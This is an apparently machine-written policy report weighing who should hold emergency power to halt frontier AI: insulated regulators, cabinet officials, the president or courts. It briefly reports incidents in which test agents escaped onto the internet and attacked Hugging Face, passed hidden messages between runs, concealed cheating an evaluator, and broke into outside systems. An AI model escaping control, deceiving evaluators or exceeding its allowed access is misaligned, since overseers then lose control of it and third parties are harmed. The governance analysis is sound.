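# Who should hold emergency authority to halt frontier AI training or deployment

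## What a power to halt frontier AI would cover

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. Such models power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, as well as software that writes code or operates other programs. Laws often identify them by the amount of computing power used to train them. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, an early and influential proposal, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) warned that these models might help a non-expert make a biological weapon, carry out catastrophic cyberattacks or evade human control, and that such abilities might appear unexpectedly.

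If one of those dangers looked imminent, somebody would need the authority to make the company stop. A halt order is a binding government order to stop or restrict the training, release or internal use of an AI model. There is no settled answer on who should be able to issue one. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Perez (2026) surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found no American instrument written for AI that lets anyone halt a system in operation. When the US government forced two Anthropic models offline in June 2026, it used export-control law.

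### What an order can stop

"Halting a model" can mean at least five things, which differ a good deal in how hard they are to do and who bears the burden.

A training run is probably the easiest to stop. During a run, thousands of specialized chips spend weeks or months adjusting the billions of numbers, called weights, that make up the model. Engineers can save the weights, free the chips and resume later from the saved copy. No customer depends on an unfinished model, so a halt mainly affects the developer, who loses time and has idle hardware. The order must specify what counts as training, because developers keep improving a model after the main run, a stage called post-training. Stopping the next training run also does nothing about a dangerous model that already exists. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) treats restricting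 training, post-training and inference (the running of a finished model) as separate capacities.

A public release is harder to halt once it has happened. Holding back an unreleased model deprives the public only of the benefits it would have brought. If customers already reach a model over the internet, the developer can withdraw it simply by no longer answering their requests, but this disrupts the products and routines they have built on it. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, warned that a full shutdown could break customers' applications and, in some industries, lead to deaths or serious economic harm. They expected the problem to get worse with time. Microsoft pulled its Tay chatbot after 16 hours and Meta its Galactica model after three days, before much could come to depend on either. A business that has relied on one model for a year is more exposed, and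 TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes a government-ordered outage as a threat to business continuity for any firm without a second model ready to take over.

Agents also complicate a halt. An agent is a model joined to a program that carries out the model's instructions, such as sending an email or moving money. Perez counts six places where someone could interrupt an agent: the model, its connections to outside tools, the server that runs the program, the servers that run the model, the chips underneath and the electricity supply. Different firms often control these. Instructions already issued may still go through after the developer stops the model, and the program may find another route if a customer cuts off one tool. Interrupting an agent also doesn't recall messages it has sent or payments it has made.

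An order can also cut off only some users and leave the model running. O'Brien and colleagues describe measures such as blocking named accounts, admitting only approved ones, capping the number of requests and switching off a single ability. A hospital could then keep its service while a suspected attacker loses access. In September 2026 OpenAI said it would give only a handful of partners the full hacking abilities of its coming model Astra, as Fortune (2026) reported, but it conceded that the limits would also block some legitimate work on fixing security holes, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Partial restriction also requires a way to tell users apart. In June, Anthropic had no way to do this by nationality, so an order about foreign nationals took the models away from everyone.

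Internal use, meaning a developer's use of its own model inside the company, is easy to overlook because the public never sees it. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents got out onto the open internet during an internal test of hacking ability with reduced safeguards, and some 700 of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An order covering only public products would not have applied, because no release was involved. OpenAI now treats harmful actions by a misaligned model (one whose behavior departs from what its developer intended) as a danger of internal development as much as of release. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would let emergency orders cover development, deployment and internal use, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

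If internal use stops, the company loses the work the model was doing. Stopping may also end the tests that would show whether the model is safe, which is a reason to confine a suspect model to a sealed environment rather than switch it off.

The power to halt a model in practice ends when its weights become public, because anyone with suitable hardware can then download, copy and run it, and the developer cannot shut those copies down. An order to the developer can do little more than stop it from publishing the next version. O'Brien and colleagues called their restrictions "largely unenforceable" for open models and left such models out of their plan. A government could still act against large operators, and Barnett and colleagues think shutting down a system confined to data centers is fairly straightforward. They doubt that any method would work for a system that has spread across personal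 computers. Their ideas for further research include two that would themselves be disastrous: cutting parts of the electrical grid and disabling electronics over a wide area with electromagnetic pulses.

### Emergency halts, licenses and voluntary pauses

An emergency halt is different from ordinary licensing, although the same agency might do both. Licensing requires a developer to get official approval before proceeding, while a power to halt lets the developer proceed unless an official orders it to stop, and the official normally has to justify that order. Anderljung and colleagues suggested licensing for the deployment of frontier models and possibly for their development. Biometric Update describes a Senate proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, that would make release conditional on taking part in a Department of Energy testing program. Licensing also follows a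 timetable, whereas officials must be able to order an emergency halt at any hour and on incomplete evidence.

A power to halt frontier AI also differs from a company's own decision to stop. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its Astra model. It paused the internal activities that did not yet meet its tightened security controls, as Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns* reported, and kept developing the model in isolated test environments. The restriction seems to have been real, but OpenAI chose its trigger and scope and could decide when to end it. A company that pauses voluntarily also risks letting a less careful competitor pull ahead, whereas a public order can bind the competitor too.

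A government can sometimes delay a model by asking rather than ordering. In June 2026 OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 under protest because the government asked it to, and Perez traces the government's leverage to voluntary agreements. Such a request may have the same effect as an order, but the company has no formal decision to challenge and the government doesn't have to give its reasons.

### Who could hold the power

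Several kinds of office come up in the debate. An insulated regulator is an expert agency whose heads the president cannot dismiss or direct at will. An agency inside a cabinet department may employ the same kind of experts, but its head answers to a secretary whom the president can dismiss at any time. Both main House bills would give the power to an agency of this second kind. The president could also hold the power personally. This report uses "elected executive" to mean the president and cabinet secretaries, or prime ministers and their ministers in other countries.

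The fourth candidate is a court. Under American workplace-safety law, an inspector who finds an imminent danger cannot close the plant, and the Secretary of Labor has to ask a federal judge for an order. The Clean Air Act lets the environmental regulator issue its own order, lasting up to sixty days, when going to court first is not practicable. Perez cites both as points on a scale from petitioning a court to issuing orders directly. The two approaches can be combined, with an agency that acts at once and a judge who reviews the order afterwards.

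An insulated regulator differs from a cabinet agency mostly in having removal protection, a legal rule that an official may be dismissed only for stated causes. American statutes have long listed those causes as "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", which does not include disagreeing with the president about whether a model is dangerous. The president can dismiss a cabinet secretary the same day for refusing to lift a halt, but should be unable to dismiss a protected commissioner for the same refusal, provided the courts enforce the rule.

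Protection from dismissal only partly insulates a regulator from the president, who still chooses successors when terms expire and has a large say over the budget. The president may still be able to give the regulator instructions, so full independence requires a legal guarantee that nobody can dictate its decisions. Protection from dismissal also covers officials who make the wrong decision.

### Two errors and a cost rule

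Whoever holds the power can err by failing to halt a dangerous model (a missed danger) or by halting a safe one (a false alarm).

Perez finds the same two errors in the use of escalator stop buttons. In February 2026, a man fell at the foot of an escalator in a Boston-area station and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders walked past for more than twenty minutes without pressing the button, and he later died. But a needless emergency stop can knock people over, and Washington's transit authority once chose not to publicize its buttons because it feared pranksters. It put up prominent signs only after an escalator had strangled a rider. Making an escalator button or an AI halt order easier to use reduces failures to stop but tends to increase needless stops.

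How should an official trade them off? The simplest rule is to halt when the expected loss from carrying on is greater than the cost of halting:

*p* × *L* > *C*

Here *p* is the probability of disaster if nobody intervenes, *L* is the loss if it happens, and *C* is the loss caused by the halt, including the harm to everyone who depends on the model.

Suppose, for illustration, that the disaster would cost $500 billion and the halt $1 billion. The official should halt if the probability of disaster is above 0.2%, or one in 500, because the expected loss is then greater than the cost of the halt. At a probability of 0.5%, the expected loss is $2.5 billion, while at 0.1% it is only $0.5 billion. When a disaster would cost so much more than a halt, halting can be right even though the model is almost certainly safe, and an official who follows the rule perfectly will still raise many false alarms.

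The rule is rough, partly because it assumes that a halt would prevent the whole loss. If copies of the model are already circulating and an order would avert only a quarter of the damage, the $2.5 billion falls to $625 million and the halt is no longer worth its cost. That cost also grows with every day the order lasts, so the same evidence might justify a three-day halt but not a three-month one. Finally, the rule counts a dollar of disaster the same as a dollar of disruption. Someone who would pay extra to avoid an irreversible catastrophe should order a halt at a lower probability.

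Legislators have so far written only parts of this into their proposals. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) weighs a model's benefits against its catastrophic risk, by probability and magnitude, but only to judge whether a developer's safeguards are adequate. Its definition of the danger that permits an emergency halt, a "present or impending catastrophic risk", does not include the downsides of halting. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) directs the responsible secretary to consider, when setting shutdown requirements, whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

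Two honest, careful officials can apply the rule to the same file and reach opposite answers. With the same invented figures, an official who puts the probability at 0.5%, the loss at $500 billion and the cost of halting at $1 billion would halt the model. A colleague who agreed on two of these estimates would still decide against a halt if they read the same test results as a 0.1% chance, expected the damage to stop at $100 billion, or believed that hospitals and banks would lose $4 billion while the model was down.

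Events may not settle the argument either. If an official halts a model and no disaster follows, it is hard for outsiders to tell whether the halt worked or was pointless. Engineers may be best placed to judge the probability of a disaster, but testing the model cannot determine how many dollars to set against a death or against a country's lead in technology.

### Political override

That makes it harder to say when a politician has interfered improperly. Political override here means that a politician overrules the responsible experts by blocking a halt they want, forcing one they think unnecessary, or lifting one before they consider the danger past. If the experts are right, blocking a halt or lifting it early leads to a missed danger, and forcing one leads to a false alarm. An override corrects the experts if they are wrong.

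Removal protection helps an official issue a halt, or keep one in place, against the president's wishes. It helps much less against a president who wants to force a halt and has some other legal power that produces the same effect, because the president then doesn't need the protected official's signature.

The case for each kind of office depends on speed, technical judgment, legitimacy, and whether politicians can overrule experts. Speed matters because, Perez finds, existing institutions are weak against catastrophes that unfold too quickly for courts or agencies to build a record. Technical judgment matters because the developer usually knows its model first and best, and whoever gives the order has to be able to question what the company reports. The dispute over legitimacy is about who may impose large burdens on the public to prevent a catastrophe that has a small probability, and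 who answers to voters for the result. There is also disagreement over whether a politician's ability to overrule the experts is a safeguard or the main thing to guard against.

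## The case for an insulated expert regulator

People who want an expert agency to hold emergency authority mostly want to guard against politicians overruling it. They argue that the signs of danger in a frontier model are technical, and that a permanent staff with access to the models can learn to interpret them. A president who orders a halt immediately faces angry customers and falling share prices, while nobody sees the disaster that the halt prevented. Elected leaders will therefore tend to halt too late, so a country should put the decision out of their reach before an emergency comes. Different people make different parts of this argument, and some who accept one part reject another.

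### Reading the danger signs

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents is probably the best evidence that recognizing warning signs takes expertise. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) recounts that OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorized network traffic in May but understood its significance only after an audit in July. During those months, agents passed messages between test runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, and tried to hide that they had cheated an evaluator. Anthropic then searched roughly 141,000 records of its own tests and found three cases in which its models had broken into real organizations' systems, and later a fourth. A cabinet secretary reading a weekly briefing would not have spotted any of this. But OpenAI's engineers had full access and still needed about two months, so a regulator's staff might have missed the signs too.

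One remedy is to supervise the companies continuously, as the Federal Reserve does with the largest banks. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that one government team test models and another inspect each developer's safety practices. Testers can find that a model crossed a danger threshold while the company did nothing, and inspectors can find that the company never ran the test. An inspector at OpenAI in May could at least have asked about the traffic. Inspectors would also have to report any imminent risk of severe harm that existing standards didn't cover.

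The US government already employs some of the necessary people. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, tests models before release under voluntary agreements with developers, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) expects its technical expertise to give it a large role in future reviews. Expertise may not achieve much without authority, though. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes a proposed framework that would require CAISI to evaluate every frontier model but give it no power to block one. Developers could release a model if CAISI missed its deadline, which an understaffed agency would be likely to do. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* adds that no institution, public or private, has yet evaluated frontier models at scale.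 The claim that a permanent staff can recognize warning signs is therefore still untested.

### Why leaders may wait too long

The rule *p* × *L* > *C* shows how a political delay could come about. Suppose a leader feels the whole cost of a halt but expects voters to give credit for only a fraction *s* of the loss it prevents. The leader then halts only when

*s* × *p* × *L* > *C*

In the earlier example, a halt was justified once the probability of the loss passed 0.2%. A leader who counts only a tenth of that loss waits until the probability passes 2%. If the probability is between 0.2% and 2%, the leader leaves the model running even though the public would gain from a halt.

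Financial markets add to this pressure. By one press estimate, Anthropic alone entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that this capital "bets on speed", and point out that governments depend on AI companies for their own operations and sometimes for investment and taxes. Competition also weakens voluntary safety policies, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), because when one developer lowers its standards, its rivals have a commercial reason to do the same.

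Recent American experience doesn't fit very well with the claim that an insulated regulator would act sooner than a politician. The Trump administration forced two Anthropic models offline in June, and by August ARI complained that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". A president who fears blame for a spectacular cyberattack may halt too early, or for reasons that have little to do with danger. Advocates of insulation can say that unexplained orders strengthen their case, and perhaps they do, but they would then be arguing that a regulator would be steadier than a politician rather than quicker to act.

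### Binding the decision in advance

The argument for binding leaders in advance comes from economics, where it is called credible commitment. In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed that even a well-informed, well-meaning government can end up worse off if it picks the best available policy at every moment than if it binds itself beforehand. In one of their examples, a government wants nobody to build on a flood plain, so it announces that it won't put up dams. But people expect that once houses are there, dams will be the government's best remaining choice, so they build anyway.

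Inflation works similarly. A government promises stable prices, and workers and firms agree on wages accordingly. The government is then tempted to break its promise, because a little surprise inflation would raise employment for a while. Workers and firms learn to expect this and build higher inflation into wages, so the country gets the inflation without the extra jobs.

The flood plain example is the closer match for AI. Suppose again that the expected loss from leaving a model on is $2.5 billion. A halt costs $1 billion if hospitals and banks keep a second model ready and $4 billion if they don't, so it is worth ordering only if they do. Keeping a backup is expensive, and customers who think the government would never switch off a model they depend on won't pay for one. They turn out to be right, because once a halt would cost $4 billion, even a conscientious official leaves the model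 on. If they had believed that a halt would come regardless, they would have kept backups, and it would have cost $1 billion.

An expert who decides each case afresh falls into this trap as easily as a politician does, even if the expert is protected from dismissal. Customers have to believe in advance that the official will act, which requires either a binding rule or an official with a known disposition. Kenneth Rogoff examined the second option for central banks in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985). He found that society can do better by appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does, because wage bargainers then expect lower inflation. The equivalent for AI would be a regulator known to fear missed dangers more than the average voter does.

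That invites the complaint that such a regulator would take too narrow a view of harm. People would blame it for a disaster, but few would blame it for delaying a medical discovery by a year. Rogoff himself found that the central banker's extra dislike of inflation should be limited, because one who cared about nothing else would handle an economic shock badly and let employment suffer. Staffing could make the bias worse. In December 2024 five U.S. senators led by Mitt Romney introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, which would have created a review office with required expertise in AI, biotechnology, cybersecurity and physics. The bill let the head of the office decide whether to include people with expertise in hospitals or payment systems.

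Congress could reduce the bias by requiring the legal test for a halt to include the harm a halt would do. Anderljung and colleagues thought that a decision to deploy a model should weigh its benefits as well as its risks, and the same could apply to a decision to withdraw one. How people judge the regulator afterwards also matters. Rosenbacke and colleagues, writing about decisions inside companies, want reviewers to ask whether the decision-maker disclosed the evidence and answered warnings in writing, rather than whether things turned out well. Otherwise, they warn, "you get the surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing the sick". A regulator judged only by disasters would have a similar incentive to halt too readily.

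In the 1990s, the political scientist Giandomenico Majone extended the commitment argument from central banks to regulators in general. An elected majority cannot bind the next one, so its promises may last only until the next election. Handing a policy to an agency outside the majority's control makes the promise more durable, so companies can plan around it. Under such an agency, a frontier AI developer starting a two-year project could expect the conditions for a halt to stay the same throughout, whoever was president.

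### How far the comparison with interest rates holds

The Federal Reserve normally decides on interest rates eight times a year, and the government publishes inflation figures every month, so outsiders can see fairly soon whether the bank is keeping its word. An AI regulator might halt a frontier model once in ten years, and afterwards nobody could be sure what would have happened otherwise. It would have little chance to earn a reputation, which is a large part of why people believe a central bank's promises.

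Rules could partly replace reputation. Stock exchanges suspend trading when prices fall by a set amount, under a rule that Rosenbacke and colleagues describe as "written when everyone was calm". But everyone can see a share price, while a dangerous ability in a model may show up only as an odd pattern in test results, and somebody has to judge whether it crosses the threshold.

Rarity also makes officials more likely to avoid using the power at all. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has seldom ordered reactors to shut down. A commissioner whom the president cannot dismiss could still fear being the person who turned off a model that millions of people use, especially if it later proved harmless. Advocates have suggested some practical remedies. Rosenbacke and colleagues would require a stop to be exercised or tested under independent observation, because an untested authority is "a claim,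 not a fact". ARI would start with a smaller step, an order that takes effect at once but lapses after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend it. It would also have developers write stopping conditions into their own safety frameworks, so that an official would often be enforcing a company's promise. These measures seem sensible, but none requires an insulated regulator, and ARI itself would give the emergency power to senior federal officials in named offices.

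Central banks are also an imperfect model because an interest rate applies to everyone, whereas a halt order singles out one company, much as an order to close an unsafe bank does. Parajon Skinner (2024), in *Independence of Central Bank Supervision*, accepts independence for monetary policy but argues that bank supervision is an exercise of executive power and that the Federal Reserve has wrongly shielded it from political checks. Someone who agrees could consistently support an independent central bank but oppose an insulated regulator that can halt AI models.

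### Who has proposed such a body

Early proposals were more specific about licensing than about emergencies. In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues described a supervisory authority that could fine developers, revoke licenses or deny access to the market. They had extreme cases in mind, such as a company that kept releasing models useful to cybercriminals, caused billions of dollars in damage and ignored repeated instructions. This is closer to punishing defiance than to halting work in an emergency. They also declined to say which agency should have the power.

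In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a one-page framework for AI legislation. Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023) quotes Blumenthal calling it "the first tough, comprehensive legislative blueprint for real, enforceable AI protections". The framework, held in the legal database AGORA as *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), would have had an "independent oversight body" license and audit the developers of models like GPT-4, but it listed no power to halt a model in an emergency.

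In April 2024, the Center for AI Policy (2024), a Washington advocacy group, went much further and proposed a complete model bill. The bill would create a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration to issue separate permits for hardware, training, possession of weights and deployment. According to *RTFB*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's close reading of the bill, the president could declare an AI emergency for up to a year. The government could then suspend permits, seize weights or stop frontier development altogether.

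Supporters and critics disagreed about how long the agency's administrator could act alone. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, wrote in Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI* that the administrator could close the whole frontier industry for six months. The Center's director, Green-Lowe (2024), replied in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* that the emergency powers would lapse after two months without the president's approval. On either account, the administrator could act first. But the expert agency would be only modestly insulated, because the president would appoint the administrator and, on Green-Lowe's account, decide whether a long halt continued.

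A revised bill in 2025 would exempt developers that spent less than $1 billion on training, require independent audits before deployment and compensate innocent parties harmed by emergency measures, according to the Center for AI Policy (2025). Compensation might make an official less hesitant to act, since a hospital that lost its service would recover some money. Green-Lowe argued that it was "unreasonable to bet the world's future" on every developer always behaving responsibly.

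Advocates in 2026 have had to account for the president's new power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, although the Federal Reserve at first looked like an exception (Tarullo, 2025). Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, starts from this premise and therefore looks for independence outside the government. FINRA is a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency. An AI version would have a nonprofit board, and only the board could remove its members. Google and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, have backed versions of the idea, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly helped develop another.

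Thomas's board would write rules and run safety tests, including tests of models that a developer uses only internally. The supervising agency, which Thomas would build out of CAISI and put under the president's control, would make most decisions to suspend a model already in use. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, outlines a similar body that could recommend withdrawing a model's safety certification. In both designs, the insulated experts could warn of a danger but would depend on a government agency to take the most serious step. The FRONTIER Act similarly leaves the decision to the government. According to Rep. Trahan's office, a licensed private verifier who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary decides what to do.

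Rosenbacke and colleagues come closer to the full position, calling for an outside supervisor that has authority to stop a model and is neither paid by the developer nor answerable to it. For now, they ask only that companies publish who holds the power to stop, and they leave a contract and then a law for later. Aipolis' *A Framework for Federal AI Policy* copies the central-bank design most closely. It proposes a self-funded commission with the same number of members (seven) and length of term (fourteen years) as the Federal Reserve's board.

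### Capture by industry

A regulator that the president cannot dismiss may still be influenced by the companies it oversees, a problem known as capture. According to *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), companies usually gain this influence by lobbying, hiring former regulators and shaping the wording of rules. A frontier AI regulator looks especially exposed because only about five companies build the models and they employ many of the experts. Anderljung and colleagues warned that a regulator without enough expertise of its own is easier to capture.

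Capture would probably be hard to see in decisions about halts. Staff might accept a company's explanation for a strange test result, and nobody outside the regulator would learn that there had been a decision to make. Capture could also cause false alarms. Thomas observes that developers want their rivals scrutinized. This helps enforcement, but it could also lead a large company to press for a halt to a smaller one's model.

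The usual remedies also have drawbacks. The 2024 model bill would have barred senior officials from owning AI stocks, from having worked at a frontier developer in the previous three years and from lobbying for three years after leaving. Mowshowitz worried about revolving doors but also that these rules might be too harsh. Their harshness is a serious concern in AI, because an engineer who left a leading developer three years ago has never worked on anything like its current models. Thomas would rather pay engineers around $1 million a year, funded by a levy on computing providers so that no single developer had much financial leverage. Independent members would outnumber industry members on the board by two or three, but new independent members would need majority support from both groups, so the industry members could block a candidate they feared.

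Companies lobby presidents too. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* also describes the reverse danger, a regulator that might "retaliate against labs that fall out of political favour". Insulation helps prevent such retaliation. It does much less to limit industry influence and can even make it harder to correct, because a president could not easily dismiss a commissioner who had grown too friendly with the companies but had broken no rule. The main protections against capture are pay, funding and conflict-of-interest rules. In principle Congress could give all of these to an ordinary cabinet agency, but Thomas doubts that it would ever let civil servants earn $1 million.

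### A mandate for an economy-wide decision

Chilson, as Mowshowitz quotes him, called the agency in the 2024 bill "democratically unaccountable". In Reason he objected that it would fund itself through fees and fines, which would weaken Congress's control over its budget, and that its head could tighten rules much more easily than loosen them. The bill's drafters had tried to give the agency a mandate by having Congress declare it "expressly authorized to make policy judgments regarding which safety measures are necessary". American courts sometimes strike down sweeping regulations on the ground that Congress never clearly granted so much power, and this wording was meant to prevent that.

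Voters might object to a regulator's power to halt AI work even if the law clearly grants it. Majone himself thought that agencies outside majority control were suited to policies from which nearly everyone gains, and that elected politicians should decide whether to take from some people for the benefit of others. A halt fits both descriptions, because it may protect the whole public while one company and its customers bear the losses. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) favors competing private overseers over a central regulator, and calls the decision whether to allow open release of the most advanced models "a difficult matter of both technocracy and politics". In *Reform the Federal Reserve's Governance to Deliver Better Monetary Outcomes*, Katz and Miran (2024) consider pure independence incompatible with democracy even for central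 banks.

Advocates can reply that Congress could set the goal and leave the technical judgment to the regulator. Congress tells the Federal Reserve to pursue stable prices and high employment, and the Federal Reserve works out what interest rate will achieve them. Congress could likewise decide what chance of mass casualties the country will tolerate and leave the regulator to estimate whether a model exceeds it. But the harm a halt would do depends on the model and the day, so a limit that seemed right for a chatbot might be badly wrong for a model that runs hospital systems.

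Time limits deal with some of this. ARI's scheme would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it, giving elected politicians a regular chance to change the terms. The 2024 bill, as Green-Lowe described it, would give them a say much sooner. An expert could take a model offline without anyone's approval, but would need the president's agreement to keep it offline for more than two months.

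## The case for elected leaders and their cabinet

Supporters of the elected executive would reverse that arrangement. Experts would still test models and report their findings, but the president or a cabinet secretary would decide from the first hour whether to halt a model. Most of the arguments for this are older than AI and usually concern a choice between a president and a legislature, court or council, so some are weaker when the alternative is an expert agency.

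### One person to decide and to blame

In *The Federalist 70* (1788), Alexander Hamilton defended the proposed Constitution's choice of a single president. One person, he wrote, will usually act with more "decision, activity, secrecy, dispatch" than a group, and each person added makes the group slower. He warned that council members who lose an argument may try to make the chosen policy fail. Hamilton accepted such quarrels in a legislature, where delay often leads to better laws, but he saw no similar benefit in an executive, least of all in war.

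Hamilton cared just as much about the public knowing whom to blame. When several people share a decision, each can blame the others, and a leader can say "I was overruled by my council". Hamilton had seen this in New York, where the governor and a council jointly appointed officials. After some scandalous appointments, the governor blamed the council, the council blamed the governor's nominations, and the public could not tell who was responsible.

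This argument counts most against a commission, such as the seven-member one that Aipolis proposes. Suppose its members vote four to three to leave a model running, and someone uses the model to attack a power grid. The three can say they voted to halt it, the four can say the staff misled them, and the public can't vote any of them out. An agency with a single head, like the administrator in the 2024 model bill, could act as decisively as a president, but it would still lack what Hamilton called "a due dependence on the people".

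Elena Kagan, now a Supreme Court justice, worked in Bill Clinton's White House, where the president publicly ordered agencies to act and presented the results as his own. In *Presidential Administration* (2001), she argued that this practice made it easier for voters to see who was using the government's power and gave them some influence over it. A president needs support across the country, whereas an agency left alone tends to listen to its own staff, interest groups and a few congressional committees. Kagan conceded that presidents sometimes serve narrow interests too, but she thought the alternatives were worse.

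President Trump gave a blunt version of this view in September 2026, writing that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (quoted in Salina Post's *What President Trump says is enough to contain rogue AI*, 2026). He added that his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. House Speaker Mike Johnson also wanted Trump, rather than Congress, to take the lead. Trump was at least claiming the decision as his own, as Kagan wanted presidents to do, so voters know whom to blame if halting Anthropic's models was a mistake.

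But Kagan's argument doesn't fit a halt order very well. She wanted presidents to stay out of purely scientific findings, and out of prosecutions and hearings that concern particular firms, where politics can descend to "personal favors and vendettas". A halt order depends partly on scientific findings and usually names one firm. The Cato Institute expects that a government with the power to approve models would punish companies it disliked. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, worries that an administration might demand concessions from developers, at first protections against cyberattacks and later an explanation of why a model disagrees with federal policy.

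Companies can also win favors. In May 2026 Trump was about to sign an order creating a voluntary review of frontier models. About three hours before the ceremony, when some executives were already flying to Washington, the White House called off the signing after what Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) describe as "a few last-minute calls".

The president, rather than Congress, could set the level of risk the country will tolerate and leave experts to apply it to each company. This would keep much of Kagan's argument, since she favored a strong presidential role where agencies have to protect health and safety despite scientific uncertainty and competing interests. The arrangement would work less well in an emergency nobody had foreseen, because the president would be setting that level with one company in mind.

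### Emergencies and public opinion

A president also has the advantage of speed in a crisis. Prakash (2013), in *The Imbecilic Executive*, points out that the president is always on duty, doesn't have to win a vote and can decide without hearing from the people affected, so presidential decisions can be "rapid, even hasty".

The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue in *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State* (2009), and later in their book *The Executive Unbound*, that the president gains power in a crisis whether or not the law provides for it. The public demands action, they write, and legislators and judges, who know how little they understand the crisis, have "no real choice but to hand the reins to the executive". Congress authorized the president to use force a week after the September 11 attacks in 2001, and the Supreme Court did not reach the merits of a case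 on the president's counterterrorism powers until 2004. During the 2008 financial crisis, the Treasury asked for authority to spend some $700 billion. The House of Representatives refused at first, but after stock prices plunged, Congress granted the core of the request.

If Congress and the courts cannot do much to restrain a president, voters and rival politicians may have to. Posner and Vermeule observe that George W. Bush claimed sweeping powers after 2001 but deferred to Congress in 2008. They attribute much of the difference to his loss of popularity and credibility. This is some evidence that public opinion restrains presidents, although it comes from one president and two very different crises.

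In 2023, The New Republic's *The Best Safeguard Against Artificial Intelligence Is the Constitution* proposed that the president declare a national emergency and put nonvoting, government-paid directors on the boards of OpenAI, DeepMind and their competitors. The directors would have access to all internal documents on AI development, and their reports would help the government decide when to impose a pause. Congress would receive the reports and could override the arrangement, which would lapse after a year unless renewed. The article argued that the president's war powers already allowed this, and that in a true emergency the president could ignore a contrary Supreme Court ruling. Few supporters of presidential authority would go that far, and even the claim about existing powers is disputed. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) concluded that the administration had no authority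 to make the vetting of frontier models mandatory.

Past crises show why someone should be able to act before Congress or a court does, but that person need not be the president. Some of the emergency action in 2008 relied on the Federal Reserve, a politically insulated regulator, which used a power dating from 1932 to lend to failing firms.

A quick decision doesn't guarantee a quick halt. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) found that if a developer lost control of a model, neither federal nor state officials could quickly and lawfully cut its electricity. Even if they did cut grid power, backup generators might keep the model running, as on-site power did for data centers that lost their grid connection in two recent events.

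Public opinion is probably a weaker check on AI halts than on wars or bank rescues, since voters cannot see a disaster that didn't happen. Defenders of presidential power can answer that voters don't need to assess every order, because they can judge whether a president is generally competent and honest and withdraw their support if not, as they did with Bush. But a review of *The Executive Unbound* from the Mises Institute, a libertarian think tank, raises the case of a leader who sincerely wants to serve the public but is badly mistaken about how. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) shows how this might happen with AI. A president who sincerely believes the risks are a hoax will fail to order some needed halts, and voters may find out only after a disaster.

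During the coronavirus pandemic, Posner (2020) wrote in *The Executive Unbound, Pandemic Edition* that his earlier optimism was harder to sustain under Trump. He noted that Congress could not take back emergency powers without enough votes to override a veto. He asked whether the country could tolerate such a powerful presidency with such weak institutional checks, but offered no alternative design.

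### Defense, diplomacy and China

The national-security argument is a stronger reason to prefer a president over an expert regulator. The harm from halting an American model depends partly on what other countries are doing, and the model's test results don't include that information.

In the earlier example, a $1 billion halt was worth ordering to avoid an expected loss of $2.5 billion. If intelligence agencies know that a Chinese developer is about to finish a comparable model, and the government values the lead it would lose at $2 billion, the cost of halting rises to $3 billion and the halt is no longer worth ordering. If the agencies instead learn that foreign hackers are preparing to use the American model against hospitals, the probability of disaster might rise from 0.5% to 2%. The expected loss would then be $10 billion, which justifies a halt even at the higher cost. A regulator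 who had seen only the test results would have made the same decision in both cases.

A regulator's staff could get security clearances and read the same intelligence as the cabinet, but they would have a harder time deciding what a lead over China is worth, because that depends on the country's military plans and how much risk of war it will accept. They also could not negotiate with other governments. A president might offer to halt an American model if China halted a similar one, or warn an ally before switching off a model that its hospitals use.

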